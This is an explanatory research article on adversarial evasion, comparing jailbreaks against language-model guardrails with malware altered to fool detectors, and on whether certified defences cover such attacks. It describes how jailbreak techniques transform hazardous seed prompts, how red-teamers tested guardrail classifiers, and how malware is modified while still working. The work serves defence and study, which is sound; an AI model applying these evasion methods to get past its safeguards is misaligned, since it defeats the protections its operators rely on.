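# What Jailbreaks and Evasive Malware Must Preserve, and Whether Certified Defences Can Cover It

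## What are malware evaders and jailbreakers bound to preserve, and what is a certified set?

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained classifier gives the answer an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the word for attacks on a model already in service and calls the altered input an adversarial example. People who write malware (malicious software) evade antivirus products, and people who jailbreak a language model evade the safeguards that would otherwise make it refuse their requests. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get around restrictions on its output through the prompt.

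Malware evaders and jailbreakers can disguise their inputs only so far. Malware must still run, and the model must still understand a jailbreak request well enough to give a useful answer. This limit matters to defenders because some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change of a certain kind can alter the classifier's decision. If the proof covered every disguise that still works, evasion would be impossible, at least for inputs the classifier gets right before they are disguised.

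### The systems under attack

A static malware detector judges a file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and a feature format that turns a Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. These include how often each byte value occurs, what the file's headers contain, which of 76 text patterns appear in it, details of its digital signature (such as the number of certificates and whether the certificate is self-signed), and the warnings a parser produces when reading it. A model trained on labelled files converts the numbers into a score, and the detector flags files that score above a threshold. (Other detectors skip the hand-made features and feed the raw bytes to a neural network.) Researchers call the set of actual files the problem space and the set of possible number lists the feature space. An attacker can change the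 numbers only by editing the file.

Such detectors do well on ordinary malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of the malicious test files while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The model does substantially worse on a "challenge" set, which Joyce and colleagues built from 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file as malicious. Collection took 64 weeks and averaged about a hundred files a week. Some of the files may have been missed because they were new rather than disguised, so the set is evidence that malware gets past detectors, but weaker evidence of how.

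A large language model usually has two layers of protection. The first is further training, after the model has learned from a large body of text, on example answers and human preferences, partly so that it declines harmful requests. The second is a guardrail classifier, a separate model that reads the exchange and blocks what looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply as it streamed out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, because a reply in coded language can look innocent alone. To save money, a first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage.

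The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to break it, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions as fully as an unguarded model would. An earlier two-stage version had also gone through its own bounty programme without such a break, but expert testers outside the programme then used a lot of effort and automated tools to find jailbreaks that worked across the whole subject area. A defence that has survived testing may still fail against an attack nobody has tried yet, which is the main reason people want proofs.

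### What has to survive the disguise

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) puts malware among the attacks with a payload constraint, which means the attacker may produce any file that still does its damage. The file need not resemble an earlier one or look like anything in particular to a person.

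For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is the harmful purpose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps that purpose constant by design. It starts from a plain hazardous request, called a seed prompt, and uses a known jailbreak technique to change the request's wording, order or representation. The assumed attacker can send one prompt and read one reply, with no access to the model's internals. Across eight openly downloadable models and 264 seed prompts, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the transformed ones.

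That average obscures the results for three of the larger systems, which gave *fewer* unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, among them real robustness, refusals triggered by the look of the jailbreak, and a failure to understand the transformed prompt. If the last explanation is right, some of the disguises broke the attacker's own constraint because the model could no longer recognise the purpose of the request, much as a change to a malware file can stop it from running.

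The parallel is imperfect. A program can be run to see what it does, but deciding whether two requests have the same purpose requires judging what they mean. Researchers also disagree about whether a preserved purpose should define a jailbreak at all. But both constraints determine, for any given program or request, which altered versions would still be useful to the attacker.

### What a certificate proves

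Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input. A perturbation set $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that a defence is meant to withstand; Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the examples one considers equivalent to $x$. A certificate is a proof that the decision is the same throughout the set:

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in N(x).$$

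This is the form that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, use. In practice $N(x)$ is nearly always a ball, which is to say everything within some distance $r$ of $x$:

$$N_r(x) = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le r\}.$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the proof succeeds. For images, the distance measures changes in pixel values. For files and sentences, it can be edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Huang and colleagues certify a malware detector against edits of up to 128 bytes on most of their test files. Some methods give an exact proof by tracing the whole set through the network. Randomized smoothing is more flexible. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote, which yields a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. If the vote is too close, the method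 gives no certificate.

A language model produces free text, so we have to choose a definite decision for the formula to describe. The obvious candidate is the guardrail's verdict (allow or block). The model's choice between answering and refusing could also work if we define it precisely enough.

A certificate is attractive because it covers every method of finding a bad $x'$ inside the set, including methods nobody has thought of. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a *different* answer, and does not guarantee that the current answer is right. Their example is a useless classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with the same confidence, yet can be certified everywhere. Likewise, if a detector has already accepted a disguised malicious file, it may have a valid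 certificate that it will also accept that file's neighbours.

### Why pixels, and why real attackers care so little about them

Most work on certificates grew up around images, and its perturbation sets show it. The standard set is

$$\{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures its size. In one common version no pixel may move by more than 8/255 of its full range.

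An altered image shows a fault in a classifier only if the correct answer has stayed the same. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Position*, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Researchers wanted to capture "looks the same to a person", but nobody has a formula for that. They used tiny pixel changes because small enough ones do look the same, and a computer can measure them, search over them and prove things about them. Researchers could also use the same $\epsilon$ and compare results. Rando and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, because a vision system that fails on invisible changes is not robust, but one that passes may still fail on visible ones.

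Gilmer and colleagues had two complaints. One is that pixel distance is a bad measure even of visual similarity, which it is supposed to measure. Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms. Images at exactly the same distance from an original can also look anywhere from nearly identical to it to badly damaged.

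The more damaging objection is that attackers seldom need an altered input to look like the original. Gilmer and colleagues grouped attackers by the constraints they must meet and looked for a real system to illustrate each one.

| What the attacker must respect | An example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable next to the original | No compelling case found |
| The content of a given original must survive | Pirated streaming of a boxing match, where viewers put up with cropping |
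| The input must not arouse suspicion | A disguise that passes both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| The input must carry some payload | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The first row is closest to the usual rules of the literature, which Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers. They did not deny that subtlety can help an attacker keep deniability or last longer before discovery, but an attacker who cannot manage it will use something cruder. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers repeatedly imagined an attacker who fools a self-driving car by subtly altering the sign, but the same attacker could knock it over.

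They were blunter about malware, finding it implausible that a malware author would take a random malicious file and change only a few entries in the defender's list of features, given the enormous range of code changes that leave a program working. Part of this objection concerns the starting point, because a certificate is always defined relative to a particular $x$. Somebody who writes a new program from scratch has no $x$, and neither does somebody who composes a deceptive prompt without first writing the honest one. Benchmarks supply an $x$ by starting from seed prompts, but real attackers don't have to start from one.

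Some field evidence is consistent with the view of Gilmer and colleagues. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimization. Such edits can change many pixels by large amounts. The study covers only one product and only pages the detector was already unsure about, so the most successful evasions may be missing from the sample.

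For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues go further and argue that there is no meaningful bound on how far an attacker may change the input. The right answer for an altered image depends on the original image, so it makes sense to require the attacker to stay close to it. But a language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt, so a jailbreaker has no reason to stay close to any starting prompt.

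### Two ways for a certified set to miss

The set $T(x)$ contains the altered versions of $x$ that would be useful to a real attacker, which are the files that still run the payload or the prompts that still obtain the harmful help. The certified set $N(x)$ can differ from $T(x)$ in two ways.

Under-coverage means that real attacks lie outside the certified set, where the proof guarantees nothing. Wong and Kolter formally define the opposite case, which they call the necessary subset property. For an original $x$ and a real altered version $\tilde{x}$, the perturbation set has this property, up to an error $\delta$, if it contains some $x'$ with $d(x', \tilde{x}) < \delta$, where $d$ measures distance. In other words, the set comes close to the changes that actually happen. For sets that lack the property, they propose collecting pairs of originals and altered versions and training a generator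 to imitate the alterations, which they did for image corruptions and lighting changes. But a set that contains everything also has the property, so the property alone isn't enough.

Over-coverage means that the certified set contains inputs whose correct label differs from the original's. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which becomes "He loves cat" or "He hates cat" when one word is replaced. If a sentiment classifier labels the original sentence positive and holds a certificate for all one-word changes, it must also label "He hates cat" positive, so the certificate is valid but guarantees a mistake.

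A full paraphrase of "He likes cat", such as "Feline company makes him happy", has about the same meaning but shares no words with it. If the set allows only word replacements, the paraphrase lies outside it at any radius, because it has five words and the original has three. If the set also allows insertions, the edit distance is five. A set of radius five would therefore include the paraphrase, but it would also include every other sequence of five words or fewer, such as "He hates cat" and "Shares fell in Frankfurt". A classifier certified at that radius must give them all the same label. At radius one, the set still includes "He hates cat", which has the opposite meaning, but excludes the paraphrase.

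Changing the radius won't fix this, because the problem is the distance measure. Huang and colleagues mention researchers who instead allow only synonym substitutions. That excludes "hates" but still doesn't include the paraphrase.

The same thing happens with requests to a chatbot. "How do burglars get in?" and "How do burglars get caught?" differ by one word, and a guardrail might reasonably treat them differently, while a long story built around the first question could keep its purpose and share almost none of its wording. Over-coverage is probably less serious for malware than for language, because most random edits to a program just break it, and a detector that blocks a broken copy of a malicious file has done little harm. Under-coverage is a worry for both. How serious each problem is depends on how far the certified set overlaps the set of changes that preserve function or intent,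 which varies with the attack and the proof.

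## How do researchers establish that evasive malware still works?

Researchers can compare a certified set with the attacks that matter only if they know which altered files still work. For years, few of them ran the files to check. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) lists eleven earlier attacks on Windows malware detectors. Seven had no empirical check that the altered files still worked, one relied on manual examination, and three used a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious programs. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to keep the malware working. Unlike changing one pixel in an image, changing one byte in a program can stop it from running. The survey also described running every altered file in a sandbox as inefficient and unrealistic, which helps explain why so many researchers skipped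 it.

### Four constraints on an attack that uses real programs

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the requirements for such an attack. Let $z$ be a program and $\varphi(z)$ the list of numbers that a detector computes from it. For software, $\varphi$ has no inverse, because several programs can share one list and many lists belong to no program. An attacker who knows which numbers would fool the detector may therefore still have no file that produces them. The attacker needs a sequence of edits $t$ that makes the detector accept $\varphi(t(z))$ and meets four constraints.

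| Constraint | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | $t$ uses only edits from a stated set $\mathcal{T}$ | The attacker can add code but cannot remove any |
| Preserved semantics | $[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![t(z)]\!]^{\tau}$ for every test $\tau$ in a suite $\Upsilon$ | The program gives the same output for the same input |
| Plausibility | $\pi(t(z)) = 1$ for every check $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$ | A reviewer believes that a person wrote the code |
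| Robustness to preprocessing | $A(t(z)) = t(z)$ for every operation $A$ in a set $\Lambda$ | A tool that strips out dead code changes nothing |

Here $[\![z]\!]^{\tau}$ stands for what program $z$ does under test $\tau$. Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for the four constraints together, so the set of versions useful to an attacker becomes

$$\{\,t(z) : t \text{ satisfies } \Gamma\,\}.$$

In their sketch of the feature space, this set consists of two separate patches. It need not be round, whereas most certified sets are balls centred on the original.

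They use $\Omega$ for the constraints on feature lists that follow from the constraints on real programs. (If attackers can only add code, for instance, some features can switch on but never off.) They also prove that an attack with a real program can succeed only if some feature list allowed by $\Omega$ fools the detector. A defender who proves that the decision is constant over everything $\Omega$ allows has therefore ruled out every real attack of that kind, without examining any programs. However, $\Omega$ may allow many lists that no working program produces, and the defender has to prove the decision for those too. The guarantee fails if $\Omega$ leaves out lists that real edits can reach.

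A feature list that fools the detector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can change the features at will. This is roughly true of images, whose pixels an attacker can set one by one, but rarely true of programs.

### Why a test suite stands in for equivalence

For the second constraint, Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by testing. Two programs are equivalent with respect to a test suite $\Upsilon$ if they produce the same results on all its tests. Ideally, the constraint would require the altered program to behave exactly as the original does, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two arbitrary programs behave identically.

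This makes equivalence depend on which tests the researchers choose. Adding a test can only shrink the set of versions that count as equivalent, and a weak set of tests accepts files that are useless to an attacker. If the only test is whether an app installs, then an app that has lost its malicious code still counts as equivalent to the original.

Their own experiment shows how limited the test suite can be in practice. They altered Android malware to evade Drebin, a detector that records which components an app contains (permissions, web addresses and so on) and adds up a weight for each. Their main argument that the apps still worked was that the edits only added code, which was set up never to run. They also installed and started each app on an emulator, software that imitates a phone. They called this a smoke test and acknowledged that it could not explore every path through the app.

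Pierazzi and colleagues reported that 100% of the altered apps evaded the detector, but that figure excludes apps whose modification crashed the editing tool. The tool modified between 73.3% and 89.5% of apps without crashing, depending on the detector and on how confidently the attack had to fool it. They blamed the crashes on bugs in a research prototype, which is fair if the claim is only about what is possible in principle. But an attacker using that prototype would have had a success rate of at most 89.5%, even without checking whether the surviving apps still did any harm.

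### Side-effect features

An edit to a program seldom changes only the feature the attacker had in mind. New code may need parameters, supporting classes or a permission, and the detector sees those as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as a vector $\eta$:

$$\varphi(t(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $x = \varphi(z)$ is the original feature list and $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted.

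A small example, adapted from Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, shows the effect. A detector looks at three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and gives them weights of −0.5, 1 and 1. It flags an app whose total is above zero. The original app has only the second feature, so its list is $(0,1,0)$ and its score is 1. Hiding that feature should produce $(0,0,0)$ and a score of 0, which is enough to pass. But suppose that the edit needs some supporting code, and that this code switches on the third feature:

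$$(0,1,0) + (0,-1,0) + (0,0,1) = (0,0,1).$$

The score is 1 again, so the attacker has gained nothing. With other weights the side effect could have helped, because it depends on what the program requires to run and is unrelated to the detector.

The example also shows why distance in feature space is a poor guide to what attackers can do. The feature lists that differ from the original in at most one place include $(0,0,0)$, which may correspond to no working app, but exclude $(0,0,1)$, which a single edit produced.

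In real apps, the gap between planned and actual feature changes can be large. Scano and colleagues repaired the attack code published by Pierazzi and colleagues and measured how it changed apps. To evade Drebin, a hypothetical attacker who could switch features directly needed to change 1.0 feature on average. By the attack's own count, it should have changed 5.0, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7. The attack also altered more than 900 app components on average and increased file size by about 24%. Against a hardened version of Drebin, the three feature counts averaged 6.2, 13.3 and 26.6.

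Pierazzi and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to work out the side effects in advance, because nobody can write $\Gamma$ down as a formula. Scano and colleagues disagree about Drebin, whose features correspond closely to recognisable pieces of an app. This disagreement affects whether a defender can describe the reachable feature lists well enough to prove something about them.

### Testing the Android attacks again

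Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had compared in any detail what the app did before and after it was altered. Two had checked only that the altered app could be put back together. Others installed the app, launched it or looked for particular messages in its logs, often by hand and on a few samples. Malicious code often runs in the background without touching the screen or writing to a log, so an app can pass all these checks even if its harmful part has stopped working.

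Their own test used a physical phone, because some malware detects emulators and some apps will not install on them. A script worked through each app's buttons and menus in a fixed order while other tools recorded errors and watched for calls to sensitive Android functions, such as those for storage and networking. An altered app passed the log test if it ran without a fatal error and never executed the code that was supposed to stay idle. It passed the trace test if it also called every monitored function that the original had called. Each pair of original and altered apps ran for four minutes.

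The results depend heavily on how hard one looks.

| Attack | Installation (smoke) test | Execution logs | Behaviour traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| The same, after a second repair | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 |
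| Scano and colleagues | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 |

As released, the code of Pierazzi and colleagues built only four of a hundred apps against Drebin, and none against the hardened version. After the first repair, all hundred built and installed. Scano and colleagues then ran fifty of them, but none got past start-up, because Android rejected some of the supporting code that the editing tool had added. The second repair removed that code. All fifty then ran without fatal errors, and 32 matched the original's behaviour. (The figure is 38 in the paper's text but 32 in its table.) Both repaired versions had perfect scores on the smoke test, even though none of the apps run from the first got past start-up and most of those from the second worked.

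ADE could not rebuild any app from the collection used in the study, so Scano and colleagues tested altered apps that ADE's creators had published. Of the fifty they tested, thirty crashed and only eight kept their original behaviour.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, and the comparison favours it. The trace test can also fail an app for reasons unrelated to the disguise. Of their attack's four failures, two came from apps that broke when they were only unpacked and repacked, and two from limitations of the monitoring tool. Similar faults may explain some of the other attacks' failures. The published procedure records each version once, so an app that behaves differently from run to run could fail by chance.

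A pass can also mislead, because the test checks whether the same functions appear but reveals little about the data passed to them. An app that still opened a network connection but sent the stolen contacts to the wrong address could pass. Even so, the crashes are hard to dismiss, and they show that a smoke test reveals very little about whether an app still works.

### Correcting the attack success rate

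The functional rate is the share of altered samples that still behave as the original did under a given test. Most papers report an attack success rate that counts every altered file the detector accepts, whether or not it works. Scano and colleagues correct this by multiplication:

$$\text{corrected success} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{functional rate}.$$

AdvDroidZero, an attack that assumes no knowledge of the detector, evaded the Drebin detector with 84% of samples from the APG collection. Correcting for samples that no longer work lowers this to 48%. (A functional rate of 28/50, or 56%, would give 47%, so the published figure seems to use a rate nearer 57%.) On ELSA, a newer collection, the attack's rate against Drebin falls from 31% to 18%. The attack that Scano and colleagues propose falls much less, from 94% to 86% on APG.

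The corrected figure is imprecise. With 28 passes out of 50, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the functional rate runs from about 42% to 69%, which puts the corrected success rate against Drebin between about 36% and 58%. The correction also applies one average rate to every detector and both collections. Some detectors take more changes to evade than others, and heavily altered apps may well break more often. If they do, a single rate overstates the attack's success against the strongest detectors.

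In the table, only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the smoke test, yet 42 of 50 passed the stricter log test, which would be very unlikely if the 50 were drawn at random from the same 100. Perhaps the 50 came from apps that had already installed. If so, and if the 84% includes apps that would not install, the corrected success rate should also be multiplied by 0.66, which brings it to about 31%. The choice of denominator would then affect the result about as much as the choice of test.

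### Windows malware and the problem of comparing two runs

The same malware may behave differently from one run to the next because of timing, random choices or a server that has since gone offline. So if an altered file behaves differently from the original, the alteration may not be the cause. Researchers who study Windows malware have dealt with this problem in several ways.

*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) used a strict rule. The researchers recorded each program's API calls (requests to the operating system) before and after alteration, and required the same calls in the same order with the same return values, apart from the calls the attack had added. All 18,000 altered samples passed. For one sample of WannaCry, a program that encrypts its victims' files and demands payment, they also confirmed that the altered version still encrypted files. This check is closest to what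 an attacker cares about, but it is hard to automate across thousands of samples because somebody has to know what each program is for.

*Tarallo* (2025) reports a lower rate, with function surviving in 89% of cases. The researchers ran each original and each altered file five times. They suspected that some of the remaining differences were ordinary variation between runs, which researchers cannot identify if they run each file only once.

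*PhantomCall* (2026) builds that variation into the test. The researchers ran each original twice and each altered version once, and measured how far apart two runs were by

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ordered lists of API calls, $|a|$ is the length of a list and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is edit distance. A value of 0 means identical runs. They then looked at the distances between the two runs of the originals and took the 99.5th percentile as the threshold. An altered file passed if its distance from the original's first run was below that.

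The rule allows for natural variation, but the allowance is rather large. The researchers set one threshold for each group of files, and most groups have about 300, so the second or third most erratic original in a group roughly determines its threshold. A program that normally behaves identically on every run could therefore change noticeably and still pass. The test can also fail a file whose harmful part is intact, because it compares all of the program's activity.

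Of 1,706 altered files, 147 (8.6%) failed. Of these, 64 ran but made calls that differed too much from those of the originals. The other 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although their originals had made at least 20 in both runs. The files had evaded three detectors at two settings each, and the pass rate ranged from 86% to 97% across these six combinations.

Some malware stores data, such as an encrypted payload, after the formal end of the program. When it runs, it opens its own file and reads the data from a fixed position. PhantomCall left that data intact but moved it to a different position, so a program that read from the old position would get the wrong bytes. For two of the detectors, 54 failures were of the "ran but differed" kind. Of these 54 files, 52 carried appended data and 51 imported the functions that programs typically use to read themselves.

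The researchers inferred the cause from these traits without observing it directly. It would help to know how many of the files that passed have the same traits. They do make this comparison for one setting of the third detector, where all seven files that made too few calls carried appended data, compared with 22% of the files that kept their behaviour. I would still not attribute most failures to self-reading, because the 51 files are about a third of the total and the cause of many of the short runs is unclear.

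The case weakens any argument that an edit must be harmless because it leaves the original instructions unchanged. A program can depend on properties of its own file that a description of what its instructions do would leave out.

### What a functional rate measures

An earlier Windows study, *MAB-Malware* (2020), shows how much the chance that a file still works depends on how well the edits are implemented. It compared two implementations of similar edits. With an older public toolkit, more than 60% of files either stopped running or behaved differently after a single edit. The researchers rewrote most of the edits to handle awkward cases, and the share fell below 4%. In the Android results, two repairs likewise raised the number of working apps from one attack from 0 to 32 out of 50.

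A low functional rate is therefore good evidence that an attack, as published, is weaker than it sounds. Working disguises of that kind may still be common, because somebody could fix the attack's bugs. To decide what a certificate must cover, a defender needs to know which altered files could work, and testing one tool's output gives only examples of them.

The rate also depends on which files the researchers begin with. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports that all 6,037 samples in its evaluation worked after alteration, judging by behaviour reports from VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. But the researchers had excluded more than 90% of their original collection as non-functional. The exclusion was sensible, because testing can't show whether alteration broke a file that was already broken, but it means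 the 100% rate applies only to the small part of the collection that worked to begin with. PhantomCall's exclusion of originals with short runs has a similar effect.

Some of the excluded files may be working malware that hides its behaviour in a sandbox. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites measurements that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one technique for evading analysis. The researchers used a tool that counters common evasion techniques, and in one experiment they counted a sample as having run only if it made at least 50 API calls. PhantomCall's cut-off was 20. Neither cut-off is obviously right, and a file that makes 30 calls would count as active under PhantomCall's but not under the 2023 paper's.

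In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, the researchers instead tested each kind of edit separately on harmless programs, which, unlike malware, have no reason to hide from the sandbox. If an edit left those programs working, they treated it as safe for malware too. This takes less work than running every altered file, but it can miss faults that appear only when several edits are combined in one file, or only in programs that do things the harmless samples don't. For example, a set of test programs that never read their own files would not have revealed PhantomCall's problem.

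### Must a disguise also look normal and survive cleaning?

Everyone agrees that altered malware has to work. Researchers disagree about the last two constraints in the formalisation, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing.

Pierazzi and colleagues want evasive malware to carry no obvious signs of disguise and to survive preprocessing. They imagine an attacker who runs a service that disguises malware in bulk, which would suffer if its output had an obvious style. Antivirus companies often flag files just because their code has been obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read), so a disguise that fools the classifier can still get the file flagged. If an attack works only because of unused permissions or dead code, a defender can strip those out before classifying the file. They also mention an attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that exploited the presence or absence of font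 objects, which has no real bearing on whether a document is dangerous. Features like that are usually the first to change when someone improves the model.

Scano and colleagues would make both constraints optional. They say that no machine-learning malware detector so far includes the supposedly trivial cleaning steps, because code that never runs is hard to find and removing the wrong code breaks the app. An attack that such a step would defeat still succeeds against a detector without it. On plausibility, they point out that fooling a classifier and fooling a human analyst are different goals. They also object that Pierazzi and colleagues claimed plausibility based on how they built the apps and never asked analysts whether the results looked normal.

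This last objection seems right to me. Scano and colleagues also point out that Gilmer and colleagues found no attacker who needs an imperceptible change, but that finding doesn't cover attackers who only need to avoid suspicion. Better support is that Gilmer and colleagues' only requirement for malware was that it carry its payload.

*PhantomCall* reports that one simple hand-written rule caught 99.9% of the altered files while flagging only 0.1% of harmless programs, so an evaluation that ignored such rules would have exaggerated the danger. After a small change to the attack, the same rule caught 10.5%. A cruder rule caught every altered file from both versions of the attack, but it also flagged 9.5% of harmless programs, which is far too many for everyday use.

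How strict the requirements for evasive malware should be probably depends on the claim. A claim that an attack threatens products in use should come with evidence that the attack survives the checks those products make. A certificate should add constraints cautiously, because each one removes files from the set that the proof has to cover. If attackers ignore a constraint, the files it removed are real attacks with no guarantee against them. A defender can safely assume that malware must run, but should not assume that it must look like legitimate software unless something in the system rejects files that don't.

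## What do edit-distance certificates for malware detectors guarantee?

Nobody can list every altered file that still works, so researchers who want a proof use a set that is easier to describe. For detectors that read raw bytes, the most general choice so far is an edit-distance ball, which contains every file within a fixed number of edits of the original. Huang and colleagues proved the first certificates of this kind, using a method called RS-Del. Their ball includes many files that won't run, which they accepted because functionally equivalent files are hard to specify.

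### Voting on fragments of a file

RS-Del is a form of randomized smoothing, which researchers have also applied to prompts. The method works with any underlying classifier. Huang and colleagues used MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly, and proceeded in four steps.

1. During training, delete bytes at random from the example files, so that the network learns to judge fragments.
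2. To judge a new file, make 1,000 copies and delete each byte of each copy independently with probability $p$. The network then labels every copy malicious or harmless, and the majority wins.
3. Make 4,000 fresh copies, count the votes again, and calculate a lower bound on the share of all possible copies that would get the winning label. The bound holds with 95% probability.
4. Convert the bound into a radius. If the bound is too low to confirm the winner, abstain.

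In the setting that gave the best trade-off, the deletion rate $p$ was 0.995, so a copy of a 250-kilobyte program keeps about 1,250 scattered bytes.

Randomly deleting bytes is enough by itself to defend against insertions and substitutions, because two similar files can become the same fragment once the bytes on which they differ are deleted.

### From votes to a radius

Suppose the original file is ABCDE and the attacker changes it to ABXDE. Their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that can be made from either file by deletion alone, is ABDE. Let $\mu$ be the share of the original's random copies that the network classifies as malicious, and $\bar\mu$ the same share for the altered file.

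C disappears from a copy of the original with probability $p$, and X disappears from a copy of the altered file with the same probability. In those cases both copies are random fragments of ABDE, so the network gives the same votes. In the other cases, a share $1-p$, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every such copy of the original counted towards "malicious" and no such copy of the altered file does. Therefore

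$$\bar\mu \ge \mu - (1-p).$$

If the attacker substitutes $r$ bytes, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and the bound becomes $\mu - 1 + p^r$. Insertions and deletions also change the file's length. For an original $x$, an altered file $\bar x$ and their longest common subsequence $z^*$, the general bound is

$$\bar\mu \ge p^{|\bar x|-|x|}\left(\mu - 1 + p^{|x|-|z^*|}\right),$$

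where the vertical bars denote length. Of all the ways to spend $r$ edits, substitutions make this bound lowest, so the proof only has to deal with them. The label is safe while $\mu - 1 + p^r$ is at least $\nu$, the share of votes that the label needs in order to win. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius for edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance:

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

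The half-brackets mean "round down". In practice, the lower bound from step 3 replaces $\mu$, which nobody can compute exactly for a file of normal size.

With $p = 0.995$, an ordinary majority vote ($\nu = 0.5$) and 90% of the copies voting malicious ($\mu = 0.90$), the radius is $\log 0.6 / \log 0.995 = 101.9$, which rounds down to 101 bytes. If the attacker could only insert bytes, the radius would be 117 bytes.

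Even a unanimous vote ($\mu = 1$) certifies only 138 bytes. At that distance, the chance that a copy contains none of the edited bytes has fallen to about one half. The certificate works only because most copies contain none of the attacker's changes, so a better underlying network cannot raise the limit. A sharper proof probably wouldn't raise it much either. For substitutions alone, the certificate for an older smoothing method that masks bytes is provably the best possible for that method, and RS-Del did better at every radius when both removed the same share of bytes.

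The defender has to delete more bytes from each copy of the file to certify larger edits. For a majority vote, the formula implies that a copy keeps about $0.69L/r$ bytes on average, where $L$ is the length of the file and $r$ is the largest radius the setting can certify. The network would therefore have to recognise malware from about 69 scattered bytes to cover edits to 1% of a file, and from about seven to cover edits to 10%, regardless of the file's length.

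### How well the smoothed detector works

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Windows programs, with the underlying detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with harmless programs from a Windows 7 machine. VTFeed comes from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal in 2020. The results on Sleipnir2 were as follows.

| Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Median radius as a share of file size |
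|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector classified 91% of test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the method's theoretical limit, and certifying it requires a lower bound on the vote of about 99.7%. So for at least half the files, the detector gave almost all the copies the same label, and the method's limit kept the radius small. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network can classify such sparse fragments because some signals, such as how often each byte value occurs, survive deletion, and others appear in several places in the file.

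Smoothing reduced accuracy much more on VTFeed, from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and 86.9% at 99%, where the median radius was 68 bytes. Half the test set was malware and the detector rarely flagged harmless files, so an accuracy of 86.9% implies that it missed about a quarter of the malware.

A defender can increase the radius for malware by lowering $\nu$. If a file counts as malicious when only 5% of its copies look malicious, the median radius rises to 578 bytes for malware and falls to 10 for harmless files. Huang and colleagues adjusted the underlying network to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of malware missed hardly changed. Accepting a smaller radius for harmless files is sensible, because few attackers want a harmless program to look malicious. The smaller radius also reduces a problem with certificates for harmless files, which would otherwise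 guarantee the label "harmless" for any malicious version within 137 bytes.

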